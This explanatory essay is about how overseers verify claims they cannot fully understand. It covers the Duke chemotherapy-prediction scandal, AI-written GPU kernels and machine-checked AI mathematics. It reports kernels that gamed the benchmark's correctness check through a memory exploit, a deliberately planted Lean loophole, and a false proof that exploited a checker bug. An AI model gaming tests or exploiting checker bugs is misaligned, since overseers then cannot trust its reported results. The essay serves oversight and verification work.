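In 2006 the Duke University oncologist Anil Potti and colleagues published a method for predicting which chemotherapy would help a patient. They compared laboratory-grown cancer cells that were sensitive to a drug with cells that were resistant to it, looked for genes whose activity differed, and used those genes to classify patients' tumors. Three clinical trials began using the method to choose patients' treatment in 2007 and 2008. If the researchers had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant", the test would recommend a drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

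Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to reproduce the method because colleagues wanted to use it. The original cell data were public, but the description of the analysis was incomplete, so they inferred the steps from the results. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, called this "forensic bioinformatics". The work took them about 1,500 hours, according to The Cancer Letter's *Prominent Duke Scientist Claimed Prizes He Didn’t Win, Including Rhodes Scholarship* (2010).

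Baggerly and Coombes's work on the drug cisplatin shows why proving the flaws took so long. The published genes did not separate sensitive cells from resistant ones. When Baggerly and Coombes replaced each gene with its neighbor in the data table, the two groups separated clearly. They still had to find out which cells the Duke team had used, so they changed their guess one cell line at a time until the Duke team's software reproduced the published picture exactly. The software then returned 41 of the 45 published genes, all one row off, but not the four that the Duke paper had singled out as biologically interesting.

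Many of the errors were much easier to confirm than to find:

| Finding | What a reader needs to confirm it |
|---|---|
| The picture published for the drug temozolomide is the one published earlier for cisplatin | The two papers |
| Only 84 of 122 patient samples in a test for doxorubicin are distinct, and some appear under both labels | The posted file and a program that compares columns |
| Two entries in the cisplatin gene list refer to measurements that the chip used in the study does not make | The manufacturer's lists of what each chip measures |
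| The labels for the drug pemetrexed are reversed | The public measurements of how cells respond to the drug |
| The cisplatin gene list is off by one row | The data, the software and the idea of trying a shift |

A layperson could check the first finding by looking at two pictures. Yet the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) reports that Duke's leaders at first thought the controversy was a disagreement about arcane methodology. Part of it was, such as the argument over whether the researchers should have combined two groups of data. Those methodological disputes may have made it harder for administrators to notice that other objections were simple matters of fact.

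The Duke researchers replied that most of the errors were clerical and did not affect the tests, and that their critics had used different methods. Baggerly and Coombes objected that an answer without details makes a result impossible to refute. The evidence also kept changing. After Baggerly and Coombes pointed out repeated samples in the doxorubicin file, the Duke team issued a correction and a new list with 95 entries. Fifteen of these were repeats, and six samples were listed as both sensitive and resistant.

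### The false line on the curriculum vitae

After questions from the National Cancer Institute, Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review them. During the review, Baggerly sent Duke a report showing that all the samples in a newly posted validation data set were mislabelled. Duke's leaders did not pass it on to the reviewers because they feared that it might bias them. The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", though they noted that they could not find enough detail to replicate the papers. Duke restarted the trials in early 2010.

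On July 16, 2010, The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely described himself in grant applications as a Rhodes scholar. The Rhodes Trust, which publishes a list of all its scholars, had no record of him. Potti had also written "Australia" after the claim, although the scholarship pays only for study at Oxford. According to The Chronicle's *Three clinical trials suspended while Duke investigates Potti*, the three trials had stopped admitting new patients by July 18.

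A false line on a curriculum vitae is a reason to doubt its author, though it does not prove that a gene list is wrong. Duke had relied heavily on the researchers' account of their own work, so their credibility mattered. The timing suggests that exposing the false claim, which anyone could check in minutes, did more to stop enrolment than the long statistical investigation.

Duke was also under pressure from the National Cancer Institute, which had been unable to reproduce the cisplatin results and had asked for the original raw data on June 29. Thirty-three biostatisticians called on July 19 for the trials to stop until a more rigorous investigation was complete. The trials ended for good only after people compared the researchers' data with the original records. The statistician William Barry found the source measurements for one cisplatin experiment and saw that they differed from those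 the institute had received. With the correct measurements, the link between the test's predictions and the cells' response disappeared. Duke told the institute in October that several data sets were corrupt. It ended two of the trials in November and the third in February 2011.

A medical student at Duke had also raised concerns in a memo titled "Research Concerns", written more than two years before the events of 2010. The Cancer Letter (2014) published the memo after Duke officials had claimed that they received no reports from whistleblowers.

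### When a wrong label is evidence of intent

Baggerly and Coombes described the errors they found as simple. It is easy to shift a spreadsheet column by one row, or to forget whether 1 stands for "sensitive" or "resistant". They had seen similar mistakes in other laboratories.

Federal investigators later concluded instead that Potti had altered some of the data sets to make the predictions look more accurate, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015). In one, he reversed the recorded response to treatment for 24 of 133 patients, and in another he switched the outcome for 46 of 89 samples. The notice also covers a grant application which stated that 6 of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only 4 had enrolled and none had responded. Potti settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

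A reversed label looks the same whether someone entered it by mistake or on purpose. The Institute of Medicine reports that 12 of the 24 reversals went in each direction. The file therefore still had 34 patients who responded and 99 who did not, the same totals as the original, so an overseer who checked only the totals would have missed the error.

The direction in which the errors move the result is more informative. Random mislabelling usually weakens a real association, because it mixes the two groups. In this data set, only the altered labels supported the test. Twenty-four random reversals would be unlikely to have that effect.

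Errors that favor a result can still be honest. Researchers tend to recheck disappointing results and leave welcome ones alone, so they miss favorable mistakes more often. A single favorable error is therefore weak evidence of intent. Repeated favorable changes to data whose correct values are on record are much stronger evidence, especially if the author also made statements they must have known were false.

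### What can prove an analysis wrong

A data analysis implies a claim of the form "applying procedure *f* to data *D* gives result *r*". If someone applies *f* to *D* and gets a different result, the claim is false. A rerun can therefore prove that the analysis is flawed even if the overseer doesn't know the right answer to the scientific question.

The overseer needs both *f* and *D*. Baggerly and Coombes cite a survey of 18 papers in *Nature Genetics*, which required authors to deposit their raw data. Ten of the papers could not be reproduced even in principle.

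When part of *f* is missing, getting a different result is weaker evidence of a flaw. In a breast cancer study that used the Duke method, the published predictions for one drug scored 0.943. This score is the probability that the test ranks a random patient who responded above a random patient who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348 from their best reconstruction, but the original researchers could answer that the reconstruction used the wrong steps.

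Reproducing a published result doesn't prove that the data are real. Duke's outside reviewers worked with data that the researchers had supplied. If someone has altered the data, a correct calculation will still reproduce the published result. The overseer then has to compare the data with their source, such as laboratory notebooks or hospital records.

Contradictions inside an analysis can also prove that it is flawed. For example, a tumor sample cannot be both sensitive and resistant to the same drug, so an analysis that labels it as both must contain an error. Baggerly and Coombes used formulas in a spreadsheet to work out how the Duke team had combined its predictions for four drugs given together. The team added up the four probabilities that a patient responds to each drug, then subtracted the product of all four. The results were all greater than 1, which no probability can be, and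 the team rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1. Anyone who knows what a probability is can recognize this error without understanding the genetics.

None of these witnesses exists if the calculation is correct but the method misleads. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients a new drug and 100 a placebo. In the drug group, 40 drop out because of side effects, and 36 of the remaining 60 improve. In the placebo group, 10 drop out, and 36 of the remaining 90 improve. None of those who dropped out improved. An analyst who counts only patients who finished reports that 60% improved on the drug and 40% on the placebo, but 36% of all patients in each group improved.

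The data are genuine, and every rerun gives 60% and 40%. The analyst can defend the method, because it is reasonable to ask how people fare if they complete the treatment. But readers will take the answer as evidence that the drug works. To object, an overseer has to understand why people drop out and how that affects the comparison. Running the analysis on made-up data for a useless drug would expose the problem, but only if the overseer already suspected that dropouts mattered and included them in the data.

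A plan published before the trial can make this kind of objection easier to check. If the plan was to count every patient, the overseer can compare it with the report and show where the report departs from it. This helps only with choices that the plan covers.

A missing step is also a verdict gap, even when all the data are public, because an overseer can notice it only by knowing what a sound study would have included. In the breast cancer study, the researchers measured all the tumors from one treatment group after those from the other, on a different scanner, so any difference between the groups could have come from the scanner. Baggerly and Coombes discovered this from dates stored in the data files, but rerunning the analysis could not show what the result would have been with a single scanner. Duke also used the cisplatin test in a lung cancer trial without any reported attempt to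 validate it on patients' lung tumors. The Institute of Medicine considered this a critical flaw, but an overseer would have found no validation result to check.

### Speed claims for AI-written code

Outsiders can often repeat the measurements behind a claim that one program runs faster than another. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company reported improvements on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times and speedups of at least 50 times for some operations. It also released the kernels, so others could test them.

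Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company admitting that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let kernels skip the correctness check and still pass the company's own test.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several ways AI-written kernels have passed the group's benchmark without doing the task. One kind does nothing, so it runs very fast, and the test reads its "output" from memory the test has used before. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of kernels that pass the same benchmark with false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

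Rerunning a kernel properly takes the right hardware and someone who can write an independent test, but an overseer can expose some false claims with one division. Suppose a task requires moving 8 gigabytes of data through memory that can transfer at most 2,000 gigabytes per second. Dividing 8 by 2,000 shows that no correct kernel can finish in less than 4 milliseconds. If the report gives a time of 0.1 milliseconds, either the kernel or the measurement is wrong.

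Sakana AI's archive of about 30,000 kernels still needed screening a year later. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared new kernels with ones from the archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If a detector classified it as gaming the test or merely calling standard library routines, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. They did not run Sakana AI's kernels, and they used the company's reported speedups for those that passed. This kind of screening takes little effort, but an overseer has to trust the detector's classification, whereas a failed run on a fresh input would prove the fault directly.

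None of this shows that the AI system intended to deceive anyone. A system that generates thousands of candidates and keeps the fastest that pass a test will keep any that exploit a weakness in the test, even if the first one arose by accident. Investigators would need other evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning, to find out whether it knew it was cheating.

### Flaws that never became cases

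These cases are a poor guide to how often people catch hidden flaws, because a flaw that nobody finds leaves no case report. If investigators had proved the existence of five backdoors, the total number planted could still be five or 500.

Investigators in the known cases also had unusual access to material for comparison. Nicely could use published prime counts and an older chip, Freund had an earlier version of the library, and Baggerly and Coombes had public data behind many of the Duke results. Sakana AI published its kernels. Overseers of a secret program or a confidential data set may have no such material, and their failures are less likely to become public.

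A flaw may stay out of the public record even after someone has found it. Intel knew about the division error months before the public did, and already had samples of a corrected chip when Nicely's message began to circulate. If he had blamed his compiler and stopped looking, Intel might have replaced the design without most users ever learning of the error. Use of the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor could also go unrecorded, because someone who holds the key can predict later numbers from observed outputs without changing anything on the victim's computer.

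## AI-written mathematics in 2026, with and without a machine check

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that it takes at least *n* positive *n*th powers to add up to another *n*th power. Four fifth powers, for example, should never add up to a fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that

27<sup>5</sup> + 84<sup>5</sup> + 110<sup>5</sup> + 133<sup>5</sup> = 144<sup>5</sup>.

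Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, as anyone with a calculator can confirm. The five numbers therefore disprove the conjecture, so we can tell without reading it that any claimed proof of the conjecture contains a mistake.

Some counterexamples are much harder to check. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The conjecture concerned how fast this number grows as *n* increases, so no single set of points could refute it. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the model produced an infinite family of point sets, and that a proof is needed to show that they exceed the conjectured limit. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shortened version of the proof that people could follow.

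If a statement is true, searching for counterexamples to it won't reveal that its proof is wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a small example. The expression *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A faulty proof of this rewrites the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, although the correct form is (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). Substituting *x* = 0 exposes the faulty step, because the original expression then equals 1 and the rewritten one equals −1.

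For other bad steps, nobody has a counterexample to point to. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone argues that it must be true because computers have confirmed it up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. The argument is invalid, but nobody can show this with a counterexample to the conjecture, because none is known. The overseer has to know that checking a finite number of cases doesn't prove the rest. In the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano described, nobody could even locate the bad step.

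### One wrong sign

When OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, 2026, it warned that they were at different stages of verification. According to Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI's notes said that some of the results without a formal proof "could have issues". Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

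OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch, citing OpenAI's announcement, reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean version. One was about *Weil classes*, a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture in geometry. OpenAI did not call the theorems false, and they may still be true. It is unclear whether an outside reader, someone at OpenAI or an AI system found the error, so the episode is no evidence about which kind of review works best.

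Once someone points out a wrong sign, a competent reader can confirm the error by redoing that one calculation. But many published papers contain harmless sign errors, and only someone who understands the argument can tell whether it still holds after the correction.

The two dependent manuscripts show how an error can spread when new papers build on unchecked ones. *Coprime pairs with equal sum of divisors, assuming smooth shifted primes* (2026) studies pairs of numbers that share no factor greater than 1 but have the same sum of divisors, such as 14 and 15, whose divisors each add up to 24. Lean has checked that a hypothesis about primes implies one of the paper's theorems. That check gives no support to another theorem, which relies on a separate AI-generated preprint. The paper states with unusual openness that nobody on the project has independently verified three of that preprint's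 sections, about 2,800 lines of source text.

### What a proof assistant certifies

If the withdrawn manuscripts had come with complete Lean proofs, nobody would have needed to spot the wrong sign by reading. In Lean, the statement of a theorem and its proof are separate pieces of code. A relatively small part of Lean, the *kernel*, checks whether the proof establishes the statement.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes *Mathlib*, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions that proofs can build on. People used to write formal proofs by hand, which was extremely slow. Hales's own proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely equal spheres can fill space, took about 20 work-years to formalize. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written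 in 11 days.

An overseer can accept a machine-checked proof without following any of its lines. *When science communicators spread misinformation* (sunshowers, 2026) makes this point about the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved in Lean with Claude's help in November 2026. A science communicator had joked that the proof was 250,000 pages long and therefore impossible to check. The post responds that a computer can check every page, and that formal systems exist precisely to separate whether a result is valid from whether anybody understands it.

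A machine-checked proof gives the overseer evidence for a claim about infinitely many cases, which testing cannot do. The proof may be enormous, but the overseer only has to run a checker and read the statement. An overseer who does not understand the statement learns only that Lean has checked a proof, without knowing what was proved.

### Whether it is the announced theorem

The Xena Project post proposes four questions to ask about a Lean proof, especially if AI wrote it. It begins with whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem as a warning:

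for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This kind of error does little damage, because nobody can prove the false statement. Errors that make a statement easier to prove than the one announced are more worrying for an overseer.

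Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, planted such a flaw on purpose. For even numbers *n* from 6 upwards, the intended version of Goldbach's conjecture requires odd primes *p* and *q* with

*p* + *q* = *n*.

The altered version requires only that

(*p* + *q*) − *n* = 0.

The two versions are equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. But in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the altered version holds whenever *p* + *q* is at most *n*. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every *n*, which makes the proof trivial. The proof correctly passed all six kernel checks because the altered statement is true.

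An overseer can expose the trick without reading the code by asking which primes the proof gives for 20. It gives 3 and 3, which add up to 6. Karazoupis tried 999,998 values of *n*, and the pair was correct only for 6. So a misleading statement, like a faulty program, can have a trigger, as long as the proof gives numbers that the overseer can check, which a theorem about infinite groups may not do.

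Similar flaws also occur by accident. The set {1, 2, 4} is a *perfect difference set* modulo 7, because its differences give each of the remainders 1 to 6 exactly once. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) disproves an Erdős conjecture about which sets can be extended to perfect difference sets. Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures already contained a Lean version, but that version accidentally allowed the modulus to be 0. In Lean, arithmetic modulo 0 is arithmetic on the ordinary integers, which is a different problem. The researchers behind the disproof compared their own Lean statement with the intended one by hand. They also proved several "consistency checks", facts that the proof did not need but that gave evidence that the translation was correct, much as test cases do for a program.

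According to the Xena Project post, 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, but in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a full proof of *Lech's multiplicity conjecture*, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI released the code alongside the papers and never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem. Still, an overseer who assumed that Lean code meant the main theorem had been machine-checked would have been wrong in about 13% of cases.

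### Statements that take thousands of lines

Comparing statements is easiest when they use definitions that many people already rely on. Mathlib has a short statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example. It lacks some of the concepts needed to state the Hodge conjecture, so a proposed Lean statement of that conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of additional code.

The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the *classification of finite simple groups*, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of the Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the *sporadic groups*, the few exceptional cases that belong to no general family. The Xena Project post mentions no one who claims to have checked these definitions carefully, and it describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement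 is right.

That evidence rules out some mistakes better than others. If one sporadic group were defined incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a sound kernel would accept no proof of it. But if a mistake made the list too broad, the theorem would be weaker than the real classification and easier to prove, so the existence of a proof would not expose the mistake.

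Kallel and El Louadi measured how much a person still has to read after a machine check. In August 2026 OpenAI had published ten results with complete Lean proofs and put the statements in separate files. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a 379th as much. The statements still contain 218 definitions written specifically for these results. One result, about a problem that underlies some modern encryption, comes with its own definitions of a Turing machine and of the class NP. Someone who knows both the field and Lean has to compare each definition with its standard meaning. OpenAI describes the project in its own records as reviewed by AI agents.

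One of the ten results is a counterexample to *Connes's rigidity conjecture*, according to which certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. A critic objected within a day that the groups in the counterexample lack a property that the conjecture requires. Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved at the end of August and thought only an expert could settle it. But they found that the Lean statement includes this property and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has checked the point in dispute, because the kernel would have rejected a proof about groups that lack the property. Any remaining doubt would have to be about another definition in the statement or the checker itself.

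Even careful human teams can get a statement slightly wrong. Kallel and El Louadi cite a detail in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. It bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius *r* by

π/√18 + *c*/*r*,

where *c* may be different for each packing. The intended theorem had a single *c* for all packings, which is a stronger claim. As *r* grows, the extra term disappears in both versions, so the formal theorem still gives the usual limit on density. But the kernel could not have warned anyone about the difference, and it takes a mathematician to see that it is harmless here.

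### Compiling the proof and listing its axioms

The second question in the Xena Project post is whether the code *compiles*, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error. For a small file this takes seconds. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to claim anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled. He also advises running AI-written code in a sandbox, since it could in theory delete the user's files.

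The remaining questions are which axioms a proof uses and whether a second kernel accepts it. An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. An author could declare the desired theorem an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also has a placeholder for missing proofs, `sorry`. An overseer can guard against both by having Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. For most mathematics, the list should contain nothing beyond three standard axioms.

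Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's check of its own 26 Lean files against the four questions. Six kernels accepted all the files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now listed an axiom that the site had not mentioned. In one example, the new version of Lean proved a routine fact differently, although the theorem and its meaning had not changed. More seriously, 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved, a problem that kernels cannot detect.

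### A false disproof that Lean accepted

The kernel is itself a program and can contain bugs, including *soundness bugs*, which let it accept a proof of a false statement. Lean's most prominent recent case involved the *Collatz conjecture*, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and it also passed a week-old version of *nanoda*, the main independent checker. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of *False*, a statement that has no proof in any consistent system. Anyone could run this short proof and see that Lean's kernel was unsound, whatever they thought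 about the Collatz conjecture. The developers had a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions that refer to themselves inside another structure, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. Any part of the original that played no role in the data dropped out of the auxiliary version, and the kernel never checked it. The false disproof hid a malformed expression in such a part. Lean's ordinary input system would have caught it, but the disproof sent the definition directly to the kernel.

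The old version of nanoda did check that spot, but it had an unrelated bug that let this expression through. Its developers had fixed the bug a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, though he could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said the episode made him doubt the value of second checkers, since he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported better evidence for them. An OpenAI researcher had used an AI system specialized in security to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them.

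Fake proofs can also exploit bugs outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a short "proof" with Lean's check marks next to it. The "proof" exploits a bug in a function that cuts pieces out of text. Ilunga found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6, and Lean's developers have fixed it too.

### Checkers that come with their own proof

By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of these, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of *False* unless set theory is inconsistent.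 This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

Con-leche's consistency proof doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same checking procedure. Someone who runs both versions is protected unless two unrelated compilers have matching bugs. The argument is slightly circular, because the official Lean kernel checked the consistency proof. But this could make con-leche unsound only if the official kernel went wrong on exactly that proof.

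According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), people used con-leche to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Alpöge published it. Breitner also addresses the fear that an AI system might look for a bug in the checker because that is less work than writing a real proof. He has not seen an AI agent try this in Lean without being told to.

Trusting a Lean proof requires trusting Lean's logic as well as its software. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) start from the known result that Lean's rules are consistent exactly if standard set theory remains consistent when infinitely many *inaccessible cardinals*, which are extremely large infinite sets, are added. They prove that Lean and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who trusts the extended set theory therefore has no separate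 reason to distrust Lean's logic on such questions.

### When the written proof is not the one Lean checked

A paper and its Lean code can contain different proofs of the same theorem. When Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT their faulty proof about *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 and asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT corrected the factorization and returned a valid Lean proof. A user who knew only that the code compiled might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

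They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper estimates how smooth the solution of an auxiliary equation is. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the written proof requires control of *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, and the closest Lean version requires *m* + 5. The written proof sums terms of size 1/(1 + |*k*|)<sup>3</sup> over all pairs *k* of whole numbers. The Lean proof uses an exponent of 4, which makes the terms smaller but requires the extra derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean code uses a substantially different argument to prove a bound that contains a quantity missing from the paper's bound.

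Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they object that it does not certify the paper. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Another mathematician who needs the intermediate estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives would have to check the written argument, because Lean has certified only the weaker version.

*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a written proof that was wrong. ChatGPT drafted it, and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, produced a complete Lean version. The researchers later noticed that a rule in the draft, which was supposed to assign different outputs to different inputs, did not always do so. This confused them, since Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced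 the rule with one that worked, which they then used in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue for a limit in principle, presenting a theorem that faithfully translating mathematical text in general is harder than the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can solve. The difficulty comes from ambiguity in ordinary mathematical language. The theorem rules out a method that works for every text, but a particular paper may still be easy to translate.

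Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that a group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies in work from OpenAI and Axiom and in 29 other AI-assisted proofs. As a remedy, the group built HumanLean, a system meant to produce formal proofs that people can read and compare with the paper. Human reviewers found no mismatches in a test on nine papers, which is a small sample. Cole quotes de Moura as doubting that another AI tool is the answer. De Moura considers mistakes in a theorem's statement serious, but is less worried when only the argument differs, since the theorem still holds.

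### Theorems that nobody understands

Some mathematicians and computer scientists object to machine-checked proofs even when the statement is right and the checker is sound. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which they read it, criticize it, simplify it and use it in other work. They argued that long mechanical proofs never go through this process because nobody wants to read them. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call "industrial pollution". They argue that releasing hundreds of unreadable manuscripts uses up the limited attention of the people who could turn them into shared knowledge.

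This is a strong objection to treating the release as finished mathematics. A proof that people have absorbed can suggest new questions and methods to them, while a compiled file may not. But the objection gives no reason to doubt a machine-checked theorem. An engineer who only needs to know whether a bound holds can rely on the checked statement without learning anything from the proof.

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman raises a milder objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know a result is true until he has studied it himself. Most overseers will have to rely on authority in this sense, but they can test it more easily than an expert's opinion by running the same proof through several checkers written by different people.

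Kallel and El Louadi point out that someone who works through a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and would probably notice anything odd in the theorem's statement. When a kernel checks the proof instead, nobody examines the statement this way unless assigned to. They propose that journals name a person who has compared the formal statement with the intended question, and that authors list the definitions they did not take from a shared library.

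*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven mathematicians who work on formalization, supports large-scale formalization but opposes doing it as quickly as possible. It warns that a poorly run effort would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. The projects are already too large for anyone to read. By October 2026, one AI-generated library had passed three million lines, more than Mathlib, and the Lean code for a single theorem had passed 50 million lines.
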